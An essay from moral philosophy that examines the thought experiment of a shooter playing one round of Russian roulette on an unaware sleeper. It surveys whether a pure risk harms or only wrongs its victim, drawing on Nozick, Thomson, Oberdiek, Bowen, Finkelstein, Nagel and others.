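# The sleeping victim of a gun that never fires: what the case shows about risk and harm

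## The case: a gun that does not fire at a person who never finds out

The sleeper case is a thought experiment in the ethics of risk, which deals with acts that might hurt people but often do not. One night, the shooter enters the room where the sleeper lies, puts one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, so the gun does not fire. The shooter leaves, never does it again and never tells anyone. The sleeper wakes the next morning and lives exactly the life she would have lived if the shooter had stayed away.

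Nearly all philosophers who discuss the case agree that the shooter acted wrongly, and most add that the shooter wronged the sleeper, but they disagree about why. Some think the one-in-six chance of death was itself a harm to her, even though she was uninjured. Others think the shooter wronged her without harming her. It is also possible that the judgement is only about the shooter, and that nothing morally significant happened to the sleeper. The same question arises for much other dangerous conduct that injures no one and goes unnoticed by the person put at risk. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe 2021), for example, opens with a drunk driver narrowly missing a pedestrian who never notices the car.

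Each detail of the case rules out an explanation of why the act was wrong that would otherwise be good enough. If the gun had fired, the sleeper would be dead or injured, and nobody would need a theory of risk to see what was wrong, but the chamber was empty. She was asleep, so she didn't feel the terror of watching someone take aim. A shooter who meant to come back next week would leave her in continuing danger, but this is the only round. And because the shooter keeps quiet, she never has a reason to be upset or to change her plans.

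The fullest published version of the case is in the philosopher Joseph Bowen's *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (2022). The shooter is the sleeper's housemate and is content with having played a single round. Bowen then imagines the housemate explaining everything the next morning. The sleeper might become distressed, doubt the assurance that it will never happen again, buy a lock for her door, spend time at friends' houses or even move. The shooter could be to blame for these harms, but they come from her finding out, which happens after the shooter has done everything at issue. Bowen sets them aside as contingent, and they would not occur if she never found out.

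In real life, a person who did this once would probably still be dangerous, and the secret might come out. The story rules out both possibilities, so readers who consult their own reaction to it have to check that they are not reacting to either one.

### Where the case comes from

Elements of the case appeared earlier in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a minimal state that treats individual rights as boundaries others may not cross without consent. Risky acts are a problem for this view because an act that might cross a boundary may end up crossing none. Nozick compared mining and running trains with what he called "compulsory Russian roulette". With enough chambers in the gun, the roulette is no more dangerous to a passer-by than the trains are, yet societies permit trains and prohibit roulette. His explanation was that the roulette is not valuable enough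 to be worth its risk.

Nozick then asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. He considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and counting the act as a violation whenever the product reaches a fixed value. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If a harm that small is enough when it is certain, it is hard to see what could justify a threshold for uncertain harms, and Nozick found no principled way to set one.

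He had a different explanation of why societies prohibit assault instead of only making attackers pay compensation afterwards. People fear assault even when they know they will be fully compensated, so if attackers were allowed to assault people as long as they paid, everyone would be apprehensive, including people who were never attacked. A rule that allowed secret rounds of roulette on sleeping people would likewise frighten everybody who knew about it, and that may well justify a prohibition. But it does not give this sleeper a complaint about this night, because she was not afraid and the shooter's act made nobody else afraid.

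Nozick noticed that fear cannot fully explain why people may stop others from imposing risks. In a footnote he wondered whether someone who imposes a risk could give tranquillisers to the people exposed, so that they would not feel very afraid. Later in the book he described a man who enforces his own rights by a wildly unreliable method, but only once every ten years. Nozick thought that others could stop the man even though so rare a practice would not cause general fear, so the ground for stopping him must be something else. The sleeper case takes this thought roughly to its limit by removing the victim's fear as well as everyone else's.

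A pure risk is a risk that does not lead to the harm risked and of which the exposed person is unaware, so that it causes no fear or disruption. The idea comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a moral philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her essay "Imposing Risks", which MIT's list of her publications dates to 1983, was reprinted in her 1986 collection *Rights, Restitution, and Risk*. Thomson described an agent who imposes a risk every time he acts, although it may be that "he never at any time actually causes an unwanted outcome". The legal philosopher John Oberdiek took up the idea in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), with the proviso that "unwanted outcome" has to cover fear and disruption as well as the harm risked. For example, someone who lies awake and hears the hammer click on an empty chamber has suffered an unwanted outcome, even though no bullet hit her.

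Oberdiek asked why imposing a risk needs justification at all, whereas writers on negligence had long asked when it is unjustifiable. Pure risk is the obvious place to look for an answer, because it involves no injury or fright that could explain the need for justification.

Many writers have since used variations on the case. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, lists Thomson, Aaron James, Oberdiek, Rowe and Bowen among them. The versions differ in small ways. Maheshwari's shooter acts "just for fun". Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, requires only that the victim be asleep or otherwise unaware. Rowe's victim is awake on a park bench, enjoying the weather. Of the versions by Maheshwari, Smith, Rowe and Bowen, only Bowen's expressly excludes a second round.

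### Risk, harm and wronging

Rowe defines a risk as a probability of harm, and the other writers use the word in much the same way. This definition does not specify the kind of probability. *Evidence-relative risk* is the probability of harm given the evidence that a reasonable person in the agent's place would have. The shooter knows the gun has one bullet in six chambers and has just spun the cylinder, so the evidence-relative risk of firing the bullet is one in six. *Objective risk* is a probability fixed by facts in the world, whatever anyone believes.

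The objective figure is hard to state because it depends on how one describes the risk. Philosophers often identify an objective probability with a frequency over many repetitions. If one repeatedly spins a cylinder with one bullet and pulls the trigger, the gun fires one time in six. But this cylinder has come to rest with an empty chamber next in line, and over many trigger pulls from that position the gun never fires. Both descriptions are true of what the shooter did. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, makes the same point in discussing Oberdiek's later book *Imposing Risk*, noting that the way one characterises a risk makes an enormous difference to its objective probability. Oberdiek responds by characterising risks from an evidence-relative perspective. The story does not settle whether to do so, and some arguments about the sleeper turn out differently depending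 on which kind of risk one means.

"Harm" also has more than one meaning in this literature. Bowen uses the counterfactual account, on which an event harms someone if and only if it leaves their wellbeing, all things considered, lower than it would have been without the event. Harm in this sense does not require an agent, so a tree that falls in the wind can harm a person or a dog. It also does not depend on moral judgement, since a person who justifiably fights off an attacker still harms the attacker.

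By this comparison, the sleeper seems no worse off. She has the same night's sleep and the same life afterwards whether or not the shooter visits. But the test alone does not prove that she escaped harm, because it compares levels of wellbeing and Bowen leaves open what wellbeing consists in. If a person's life goes worse when her wishes are frustrated without her knowledge, or when she has fewer safe options than she thinks, the two lives may differ in wellbeing after all. People who argue that the shooter harmed the sleeper usually look for a difference of this sort.

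The main alternative comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. Rowe reports that three leading defenders of the view that risk harms people (Claire Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Adriana Placani) all adopt this definition. Feinberg distinguished welfare interests from ulterior interests. Welfare interests, such as physical health and freedom from coercion, are those people need to secure before they can pursue much else. Ulterior interests are the particular goals they go on to pursue, such as professional achievement or political power. Those who think that risk harms people have welfare interests in mind. To show that the sleeper was harmed, they need to identify a welfare interest that the unnoticed trigger pull set back. It cannot be her interest in staying alive and uninjured, because the gun did not fire.

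Wronging differs from harming. To wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to that person, who then has a complaint. In Feinberg's formula, one person wrongs another when his indefensible conduct violates the other's right. Rowe also gives a formula from contractualism, the family of theories that ground morality in what people can justify to one another, on which to wrong someone is to fail to treat her as someone to whom one owes a justification. The shooter's conduct fits either formula. Wronging is also narrower than acting wrongly. A man who burns a great painting that he owns, for no reason, may act wrongly without violating anyone's rights.

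### What people judge, and three ways to account for it

Smith separates the reaction to the sleeper case into several judgements. The shooter's act was impermissible, and the sleeper would surely think it violated her rights. She or a bystander could permissibly have used force, even extreme force, to prevent it. Unless the shooter had a strong reason or excuse, it would be legitimate to punish the shooter, perhaps severely. Smith adds that no amount of pleasure for the shooter or anyone else could justify the act. He treats the last three points as signs that the shooter infringed a right, though further argument could overturn them.

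These judgements are not equally good evidence about what happened to the sleeper. Anyone who uses force to stop the shooter has to act before the trigger moves, when nobody knows that the chamber is empty, so the permission to use force may rest entirely on the chance that she will be killed. The permission to punish is no better as evidence, because legal systems punish attempted murder whether or not the intended victim is harmed. Even the act's impermissibility could depend only on how the shooter behaved. The judgement that matters most for this dispute is that the sleeper herself has a complaint. Smith presents this as something she would surely think and does not derive it from anything more basic.

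The rival accounts are easiest to see as ways out of a conflict between three claims, each of which has something going for it:

- The shooter wronged the sleeper.
- Nothing the shooter did harmed the sleeper.
- Nobody can wrong a person without harming that person.

These claims cannot all be true. Defenders of the *harm account* reject the claim that the sleeper was not harmed. They distinguish outcome harm, the death or injury the bullet would have caused, from *risk harm*, the further harm of being exposed to the risk, whatever the outcome. On this view, the sleeper escaped the outcome harm but suffered the risk harm, and that is why the shooter wronged her. Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani all defend versions of this account, though they disagree about what the exposure damages.

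The *wronging account* holds that the shooter violated a duty to the sleeper without harming her, which implies that one person can wrong another without harming them. Bowen and Rowe both deny that risk is a harm, but neither concludes that the people exposed to it have no complaint. Maheshwari counts Bowen among the writers who defend a right against risk and base it on the ordinary interest in not being harmed. People can have a right that others not gamble with their lives because their lives matter, even if the gamble itself is not a harm.

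The *agent-focused account* drops the claim that the shooter wronged the sleeper. On this view, the shooter was callous or reckless, and we are judging that fault rather than anything that happened to her. Such a view relies on a distinction between evaluating a person's reasoning and evaluating what the person does, which Oberdiek thinks the philosopher Thomas Scanlon has stated most clearly. The account is most attractive to people who doubt that there is a right against mere risk. According to Bowen, Thomson decided against such a right in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), though she saw its appeal. Anyone who agrees with her still has to explain what is so bad about the shooter's conduct, and the shooter's character is an obvious candidate.

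To infer that the shooter harmed the sleeper from the fact that the shooter wronged her, one must assume that nobody can wrong a person without harming that person. This assumption is easy to miss, and it also supports the reverse argument. Someone who feels sure that the sleeper came to no harm can use it to conclude that the shooter did not wrong her, and so arrive at the agent-focused account. Agreement that the shooter behaved terribly toward her therefore does not settle whether she was any worse off.

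The claim has some support. Rowe notes that on Feinberg's view, wronging a person invades that person's interests in some respect, which suggests that every wronging involves at least a thin sort of harm. But if the sleeper was harmed because the shooter wronged her, the harm comes from the wrongful act, and as Rowe points out, that does not show that the risk itself harmed her. The explanation would also be circular, because the harm account was supposed to explain why the shooter's act wronged the sleeper, and it cannot do so by citing a harm that exists only because the act wronged her.

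Maheshwari notes that when people are asked why it was wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping man, they say something like "he could have killed him". They cite the outcome harm, the death, rather than a separate harm of exposure, which counts somewhat against the harm account as a description of ordinary thinking. Their answer is also puzzling, because the death never happened, and it is unclear how an event that never happened can make anything wrong. Maheshwari's solution is that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong, and that this general fact holds whether or not anyone dies on a given occasion. The phrase alone does not settle the matter, however, because "he could have killed him" can also describe the position the victim was in.

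### What depends on the answer

Even if everyone agrees that the shooter must not do it, the reason matters. Bowen gives three examples of why, all from areas where moral and political theories already rely on the idea of harm.

Whether exposure to risk is itself a harm affects when coercion is justified. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's conduct only where it would harm others. Feinberg held that preventing harm to others always counts in favour of a criminal law. If exposure to risk is a harm, both principles apply directly, and the police may stop the shooter at the bedroom door. If it is not, stopping the shooter that night would have prevented no harm. An obvious reply is that laws deal with kinds of conduct, and Russian roulette kills about one victim in six. This is a good reason to have the law, but it explains the prohibition by the harm to other people on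 other nights, and many will feel that it leaves out the sleeper's own claim to protection.

Bowen's next example is the stringency of rights, meaning how much it takes to override them. On many theories, a right is as stringent as the harm its holder would suffer if it were violated, other things being equal. This explains why the right not to be tortured outweighs the right not to be slapped. The sleeper's right that nobody play roulette on her seems very stringent, but measured by what she actually suffered, it is weaker than her right not to be slapped. Defenders of the wronging account have to measure stringency differently, perhaps by the harm that the right exists to guard against.

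The remaining example concerns defence. Most theories permit a defender to harm an attacker only in proportion to the harm averted. Suppose that a neighbour can stop the shooter only by breaking the shooter's arm. If the trigger pull would have harmed nobody, the broken arm is disproportionate. Bowen adds that the shooter would then be entitled to fight the neighbour off, because a person who is not liable to defensive harm keeps the right not to suffer it, and people may usually defend their rights by force. Nobody wants to accept that. The natural reply is that the neighbour is averting a one-in-six chance of death, which is serious enough to justify a broken arm. But then chances of harm count towards proportionality alongside harms, and a theory of defence has to explain how much they count.

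Bowen uses these examples to claim only that moral, legal and political theory would be easier if risk were a harm. He does not treat them as proof that it is one, and he grants that people who deny it have plenty to say about each example. But convenience for theory is a poor reason to think that something bad happened to the sleeper.

Many people believe that a victim of wrongdoing is owed compensation only if she was also harmed, and tort law, the law of civil claims for injury, likewise requires a foreseeable loss or harm. Rowe adds that if exposure to risk is a harm in itself, far more conduct would call for compensation than courts now recognise. The drunk driver could then owe money to a pedestrian who walked home without ever noticing the car.

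## Harm without awareness: the secretly betrayed spouse and the thwarted wish

People who doubt that the shooter harmed the sleeper often reason that she never knew about it, so it cannot have hurt her. If this were right, a pure risk could not harm anyone, and the harm account would fail. But the same reasoning applies to cases that have nothing to do with risk, where it is much harder to accept. Suppose a woman's husband is unfaithful for twenty years. He is careful and affectionate, their friends keep quiet, and she dies believing he loved only her. Every day of her marriage felt just as it would have if he had been faithful. Many people still think she was unfortunate in her marriage and that her husband harmed her.

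The classic discussion of such cases is in *Death* (Nagel, 1970), an essay on whether dying can be bad for the person who dies, given that nobody is left to mind it. One reason to say no is the common remark that what you don't know can't hurt you. Nagel pointed out that anyone who believes this has to accept that if a man's friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, none of it is a misfortune for him as long as he does not suffer as a result. They must also accept that he is not harmed if his executor ignores the wishes in his will, or if everyone comes to believe after his death that his brother wrote his books. Nagel thought that an assumption with such drastic consequences needed another look.

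Nagel's main argument is about why people are unhappy when they discover a betrayal. He thought the natural view was that the discovery makes them unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. If only suffering is bad, the explanation has to be reversed, so that betrayal is bad because discovering it makes people unhappy. Nagel's view also explains why their unhappiness is reasonable. If nothing bad had happened to the wife before she learned the truth, it would be hard to say what she was upset about.

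The argument is good but not conclusive. People are upset when their football team loses, which shows that they care about the match but hardly shows that the defeat makes their lives worse. A wife who learns of an affair also learns that she cannot rely on her husband in future, which is a reason for distress even if the affair did her no harm while it was secret. Real affairs tend to come out, so when we react to the secret one, we may partly be expecting pain that the story rules out.

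In Nagel's other example, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. He does not mind his condition, yet most people would call it a severe misfortune for him. Nagel located the misfortune, which does not depend on discovery, in the contrast between the man's life and the life he could have had. But the injury changes what the man experiences, so the example shows only that people can suffer a harm without minding it. The secret betrayal is needed to show that a harm can leave a person's experience unchanged.

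Other writers have taken the secret cases as fairly secure. Cabezas (2020), in *Does Victimless Damage Exist?*, quotes the philosopher Barbara Levenbook's summary of a popular argument that people can harm the dead. On this argument, breaking a promise to someone or destroying his reputation can harm him while he is alive, even if he never learns of it. People can also do these things after his death, so it is tempting to suppose that they can harm him then too. The argument starts from the claim about the living, and the disputed step is the one from the living to the dead.

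Cabezas herself is more cautious. In one of her examples, the French film *Le dîner de cons*, a man feels flattered by a dinner invitation and does not realise that his hosts want to laugh at him. She distinguishes a thin sense of "victim", which covers anyone on the receiving end of an act, from a fuller sense, in which the victim suffers the damage and is at least somewhat aware of it. The dinner guest and the sleeper are victims only in the thin sense. Cabezas suggests treating moral damage as a matter of degree, which would allow for some damage in such cases. That still leaves open whether the guest's life goes any worse for him, which depends on what makes a life go well.

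### What the wife lost and what the sleeper lost

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. The deceived wife's life contains the same pleasures and pains as it would have if her husband had been faithful, so on this theory he did not harm her. The theory implies that the sleeper was not harmed either, for the same reason. Bowen points out in a footnote that a hedonist cannot say a pure risk harms anyone, because the person exposed to it feels no different.

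According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The wife wanted a faithful husband, which is different from wanting to feel that she had one. Given the choice, she would have taken a faithful husband over one who only seemed faithful. Her husband thwarted her wish on the day the affair began, whether or not she ever found out.

Objective-list theorists reach the same verdict in another way. They hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and the usual lists include love, friendship and knowledge. The wife lacked the mutual love she believed she had, and she was wrong about a central fact of her life.

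A convinced hedonist can accept that the husband did no harm, and will conclude that the sleeper was not harmed either. For everyone else, ignorance alone does not rule out harm, but that does not show that the sleeper was harmed. The wife lacked a faithful partner, but it is not obvious what the sleeper lacked, since she kept her life, her health and her night's rest.

In Bowen's version of the case, the shooter is the sleeper's housemate, so the sleeper has a much worse housemate than she believed. This is a real loss, quite like the wife's, but the risk does not cause it. The loss would have been nearly as great if the housemate had stood at the door with the revolver and then decided against using it, and it disappears if the shooter is a stranger.

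An example without a shooter isolates the risk better. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson imagines a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never comes under that much stress, and she never learns of the condition. Stefánsson thinks the risk might still set back her interest in safety. That is possible, but few people will be as sure of it as they are that the secretly betrayed wife is harmed.

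Nagel's thought about discovery also gives a different result here. If a doctor told the sleeper late in life what she had escaped, she might shudder, but she would also be relieved. A wife who learns of an affair has nothing to be relieved about. Nagel remarks in passing that it can be good fortune when a bad possibility does not come about, and by that standard the sleeper was lucky. A person can be both lucky and harmed, like a climber who survives a fall with a broken leg, but nobody has yet found anything comparable to the broken leg in the sleeper's case.

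### Finkelstein's proposal

The best-known answer of this kind comes from the legal philosopher Finkelstein (2003), who argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that people want not to be at risk and that the shooter frustrates that wish. Finkelstein also introduced the distinction between outcome harm and risk harm, as Maheshwari notes. Finkelstein used "risk" to mean objective risk, measured as a frequency among similar people. For example, a woman has a one-in-ten risk of a heart attack if a tenth of the people relevantly like her have one.

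The explanation, as Bowen sets it out, assumes that a person is worse off when her desires are frustrated. The sleeper wants nobody to expose her to a chance of death. By doing so, the shooter leaves her with one more frustrated desire than she would otherwise have had, which is a harm on the counterfactual account. The argument works on any theory of well-being that counts frustrated desires among the things that make a life worse, not only on a pure desire theory.

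Someone who is fast asleep can still have this desire, because desires do not lapse whenever people stop thinking about them. If they did, the wife would have wanted a faithful husband only at odd moments. Bowen counts as an actual desire, roughly, whatever a person would say she wanted if asked, and the sleeper would certainly say that she did not want anyone to play Russian roulette on her. So if the proposal fails, it is not because she is asleep or unaware.

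The critics Stephen Perry, Matthew Adler and Oberdiek have pressed a dilemma about which desires are supposed to count. Adler's interest in the question was partly practical. In *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003), he argued that American regulators had no good normative basis for focusing on risk understood as a frequency, a focus the Supreme Court had encouraged in a 1980 case about benzene. He also argued that imposing such a risk should be neither a tort nor a crime if both require harm.

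Suppose first that people's actual desires count. Perry objected that "people can prefer or disprefer almost anything", including danger, so exposure to risk would harm some people and not others. Oberdiek objected that people often want what is bad for them out of ignorance. Bowen illustrates this with a man who wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. It seems wrong to say that his life goes better if he gets the pie.

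The obvious fix is to count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts, since the man would not want the pie if he knew about his allergy. But Oberdiek argued that "risk just disappears" on this view. Someone who knows all the facts knows whether the gun will fire. If it will, she simply wants to avoid being shot. A fully informed sleeper would know that the chamber was empty, so she would have no reason to mind the trigger pull.

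Bowen thinks that the desire view can survive both objections. He accepts Perry's point but says it only restates the desire theorists' belief that a good life depends on a person's own attitudes. If someone is indifferent to a risk, a desire theorist should readily accept that it does not harm her. In reply to Oberdiek, Bowen suggests that getting the pie is good for the man in one respect but bad for him overall, because the allergic reaction frustrates so many of his other desires. A man who has the same reaction after eating a pie he never wanted is slightly worse off still. Bowen doubts that this reply covers every mistaken desire, but that hardly matters for the sleeper, since she is not mistaken about whether she would want a gun pointed at her head.

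He answers the other half of the dilemma by limiting what the informed person knows. If the allergy causes a reaction only half the time, the man can know this without knowing whether the next slice will make him ill. Given what he could know before eating, there is still a risk, and he can still want to avoid it. The risk disappears only if he also knows how things turn out. Oberdiek had conceded that someone might work out a standard of "sufficiently informed" preferences along these lines.

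This answer is harder to apply to the sleeper than to the pie. By the time the shooter pulls the trigger, the position of the bullet is a fact about the present, so excluding knowledge of the future is not enough to preserve the risk. Bowen mentions a related worry, that in a deterministic world someone who knew all the earlier facts could work out the result, and he suggests asking only what a *reasonably* informed person would want. This keeps the one-in-six risk. But the point of appealing to informed desires was to stop ignorance from distorting our view of what is good for a person, and now the sleeper's harm depends on leaving out a fact that someone in the room could have learned.

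Stefánsson instead treats objective risk as the best judgement an ideal reasoner could make from all the relevant facts. Such a risk can remain even with full information, when the ideal reasoner still cannot tell what will happen. This account doesn't help much here, because an ideal reasoner would know that the next chamber was empty. By this measure, the sleeper was at no risk when the trigger moved, though she may have been at risk while the cylinder was still spinning.

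A defender of the desire view may therefore do better to rely on the sleeper's actual desires and accept Perry's point. The drawback is that the shooter then does no risk harm to a sleeper who would have been indifferent if asked, perhaps because she was too depressed to care whether she lived. Most people would think the shooter treated her just as badly.

### Why the sleeper does not want to be at risk

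Bowen's own objection is that the desire view relies on the wrong sort of desire. A desire is derivative if a person wants something only for the sake of something else, and non-derivative if she wants it for its own sake. Bowen argues that only non-derivative desires affect how well a life goes. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never gets to the slopes, so getting the snow he wanted does him no good.

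Another of Bowen's examples, inspired by Derek Parfit, involves a man who wants to eat the last apple on a tree. In one version he can reach it from the ground, and in another he needs a ladder and finds one nearby. In the second, he satisfies two desires, for the ladder and for the apple. If satisfying derivative desires, such as the one for the ladder, counted toward well-being, needing the ladder would have made his life better, and people could improve their lives by arranging to need more equipment.

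The desires in these examples were satisfied, whereas the shooter frustrated the sleeper's desire, but the skiing example can be reversed. Suppose that it does not snow, and Dan has a fine day's skiing anyway on artificial snow. He has no reason to regret the weather. Similarly, the sleeper wanted not to be at risk because she wanted not to be killed or injured. She was at risk but was neither killed nor injured. If her desire not to be at risk was only derivative, frustrating it did not make her worse off.

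The sleeper also differs from the deceived wife in this respect. Most people want their partner to be faithful at least partly for its own sake. If the wife had cared about fidelity only as a way to avoid disease and gossip, and the affair had led to neither, a desire theorist would have no reason to say it harmed her. The desire view can thus explain why the husband harmed his wife without implying that the shooter harmed the sleeper.

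The argument then depends on whether the desire not to be at risk is derivative. Bowen thinks this is fairly obvious, but he still gives an argument for it. Suppose that Bloggs would receive enough compensation for an injury that she is rationally indifferent between suffering it and avoiding it. The compensation also covers any anxiety and any general dislike of gambling. Bloggs still wants not to be at risk of the injury. This desire is strange, and Bowen's explanation is that people normally mind a risk because they mind the harm, and Bloggs no longer minds the harm. If people usually wanted to avoid risk for its own sake, her desire would not be strange.

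The example works best for injuries that money can make up for. No sum paid after her death could make the sleeper indifferent between living and dying, so nobody can construct quite the same test for her. The way the desire varies gives Bowen some further support. People mind a one-in-six chance of death far more than a one-in-six chance of a bruise, as one would expect if they minded the chance because of the outcome. Maheshwari notices a similar pattern in moral judgements, where risking an act seems more wrong the more wrong the act would be. But she allows that people who think risk is harmful in itself may be able to explain the pattern too.

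People also sometimes seem to care about a chance for its own sake. Suppose a hospital draws lots for a kidney and leaves out one patient's name. She might well object even if she learned she would have lost anyway, so her complaint may not be only about the kidney.

Bowen can accept that such desires exist. Suppose two people are asleep in the same room. One dislikes being at risk for its own sake, and the other dislikes it only because she does not want to die. The shooter plays one round on each of them, and the gun does not fire. On the desire view, only the first has been harmed. Bowen finds this very counterintuitive, but his main point is that what the shooter did to the second person also matters morally, and a harm she did not suffer cannot explain why. The first sleeper may still have been harmed, but a harm of this kind cannot be the general explanation of what is wrong with playing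 Russian roulette on sleeping people.

### Zhou's defence and Maheshwari's criticism

Zhou (2024) defends the desire view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, calling it "widely unpopular" but arguing that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm. Zhou thinks the most formidable objection is probably that risk harm does not exist, and also answers critics who think that accepting risk harm would have undesirable consequences.

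Zhou had already argued in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), that unwanted risks are harmful on a desire-based account of well-being. Zhou defines harm historically there, so a person suffers harm if and only if she is worse off than she was before. On this definition, the sleeper would have been harmed when the shooter started the round. Her desire not to be at risk was satisfied until then, frustrated for a few moments, and satisfied again once the gun had failed to fire.

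Zhou limits the claim to unwanted risks, and so accepts Perry's point that the same risk can harm one person and not another. The sleeper did not want the risk, so her case falls within the claim. But it is hard to see how such a harm could be serious enough to explain what people think about the shooter, since a few moments of unnoticed frustration would normally matter very little. A defender can correctly reply that the sleeper's desire not to be put at risk was extremely strong. If Bowen is right, though, it was strong because she wanted so much to stay alive, and the shooter did not frustrate her desire to stay alive. The defence therefore works for a sleeper who minds risk for its own sake, but for an ordinary sleeper the defender still needs a reason to think that frustrating a derivative desire can make her life worse.

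Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, takes the opposite view. She distinguishes two claims people may be making when they call risk harmful. The *constitutive claim* is that being at risk is itself a way of being worse off, because it frustrates a preference or sets back an interest in autonomy. The *contingent claim* is that risk is harmful when it has bad effects on the people exposed, such as distress. Maheshwari rejects both forms of the constitutive claim and accepts the contingent one only in a narrow range of cases.

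Maheshwari uses "pure risk" for any risk that does not lead to the harm risked, so her pure risks include some that frighten people. The sleeper, however, felt no distress and never changed her plans, so the contingent claim cannot apply to her. If Maheshwari is also right about the constitutive claim, the shooter did not harm the sleeper at all. On the question of preferences, Bowen's argument about derivative desires gives good reason to agree with her, at least about people who dislike risk for the usual reason.

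The sleeper plausibly has one relevant desire that is not derivative, the desire to live among people who do not gamble with her life for fun. This is much like wanting a faithful husband, and the shooter frustrated it completely, though she will never know. A desire theorist can say that this made her life go worse. But the desire is about how other people treat her, so an undetected heart condition as dangerous as the revolver would not frustrate it. She may also have the desire because she thinks that anyone who gambled with her life would be wronging her. In that case the harm presupposes the wrong and cannot explain why the act was wrong. Bowen makes the same point about the desire not to be at risk, which cannot explain why risk matters morally if people have it only because they already think that risk matters morally.

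## The locked door and the hidden trap: does the sleeper lose options, security or standing?

The snow in the mountains gave Dan the option of skiing, even though he never got to the slopes and the snow seemed to do him no good. Many people think options are worth having even if one never uses them. Bowen uses this thought to introduce another argument that the shooter harmed the sleeper. Perhaps pulling the trigger took away something she could otherwise have done. That would be a loss whether or not she minded risk for its own sake, so the argument about derivative desires would not apply to it.

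Oberdiek, the main defender of this view, compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Suppose a man hides a trap on the left side of a woman's usual path through a wood, and she happens to keep to the right. She is unhurt and notices nothing, but she can no longer step safely on the left. If he laid enough traps, she would have nowhere safe to walk, and she would hardly be free even if she never stepped on one. Oberdiek concludes that a single trap already takes away a little of her autonomy, and that other risks do the same.

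Oberdiek takes his conception of autonomy from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people lead autonomous lives by choosing among options and need an adequate range of valuable ones. The woman in the wood can still physically step to the left, but Oberdiek holds that a risk "normatively forecloses" an option, meaning roughly that the option is no longer acceptable to take. On this account a person can lose an option without feeling or knowing anything, as the harm account requires.

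Bowen tests the idea on a case he calls Two Doors. Chooser has to pick between doors A and B, which stand for two valuable things she might do. Locker has locked door B without her knowledge. She picks A and never tries B. If an autonomous choice requires an adequate range of options, hers was not autonomous, because only one door was open. If autonomy is also part of what makes a life go well, Locker has harmed her on the counterfactual account.

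Some philosophers would reject the argument at the first step. Bowen sketches a rival view, built on work by the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, on which what matters is how a person came to choose. A choice is not autonomous if the person made it because she saw no acceptable alternative, or if it conflicts with her considered view of which desires to act on. Chooser took door A because she preferred it, and she thought B was open, so her choice was autonomous. The victim of a pure risk never knows that an option has gone, so on this view the risk cannot stop her choices from being autonomous.

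Bowen doesn't decide between the two views. He also cites the philosopher Ben Colburn's point that a person can lose an option and still have an adequate range left. A defender can reply that every lost option reduces autonomy somewhat. But then the loss will often be tiny, and the sleeper had a great many options.

### What the trigger pull took away

Even if Locker harms Chooser, it does not follow that the shooter harms the sleeper, who is not choosing anything when the hammer falls. One might answer that the shooter threatened every choice she would ever make, because death would have prevented them all. Bowen replies with a two-stage version of his case. Behind door A, Chooser will face a further choice between A1 and A2, and behind door B a choice between B1 and B2. Locker locks B, and Chooser again goes through A. Both A1 and A2 are open to her, so her second choice is autonomous even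 if her first was not. Locker put the autonomy of that second choice at risk but did not remove it. If he had, one unfree choice early in life would make all the later ones unfree, which is hard to believe.

The sleeper is in the same position with respect to the rest of her life. The shooter might have deprived her of all her later choices but left every one of them intact. Bowen allows that the shooter may have spoiled her earlier choice to go to sleep, since a safe night was not available to her. That seems a minor complaint about being subjected to Russian roulette.

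Oberdiek has an example that suits the sleeper better than the trap does. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani, 2017) quotes it from Oberdiek's 2009 paper. Someone fires at you, and the bullet passes just beside your head without your noticing. One move to the left would have killed you, so for that moment you were not free to move safely. People turn over in their sleep, so a defender could say the shooter briefly took away the sleeper's freedom to do so safely.

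However, the bullet in Oberdiek's example was already in the air, whereas no bullet was fired at the sleeper. Since the chamber was empty, she could have rolled safely in any direction. If it had been loaded, she could have died without moving. A trap endangers only someone who steps on it, whereas the danger from the revolver depended on where the cylinder had stopped.

The defender's best reply is probably to judge the sleeper's options by the evidence-relative risk, as Oberdiek does. If a trap across a narrow path has a one-in-six chance of working, no sensible person would call the path safe, even if the trap later turned out to be broken. By the same standard, lying in front of the revolver was not safe, so the shooter deprived the sleeper of a safe place to sleep.

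That identifies something she lost, but she got it back almost at once. The legal scholar Anthony Sebok makes this objection in *Are Risks Wrong?* (Jotwell, 2013), a review of Oberdiek. He imagines the same one-in-six gamble with someone eating dinner who suspects nothing. The gun does not fire, and the diner's plans go ahead. "Your options return to where they were", Sebok writes, and he cannot see in what sense the diner's autonomy has changed. He adds that describing risk as limiting options is partly metaphorical, because often the victim has as many choices as before and a bad result has merely become more likely.

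The loss of options explains little of what makes the shooter's act so wrong. Suppose the housemate had locked the sleeper's bedroom door from outside at midnight and unlocked it at six, and she had slept through. She would have lost many more options for much longer. Locking her in would have been wrong, but nobody would consider it as bad as Russian roulette. A defender of the lost-option explanation might answer that options differ in importance, and that staying alive matters more than leaving the room. But the shooter exposed her to a chance of losing the option of staying alive without removing it, and the argument was supposed to show that this exposure is itself a loss.

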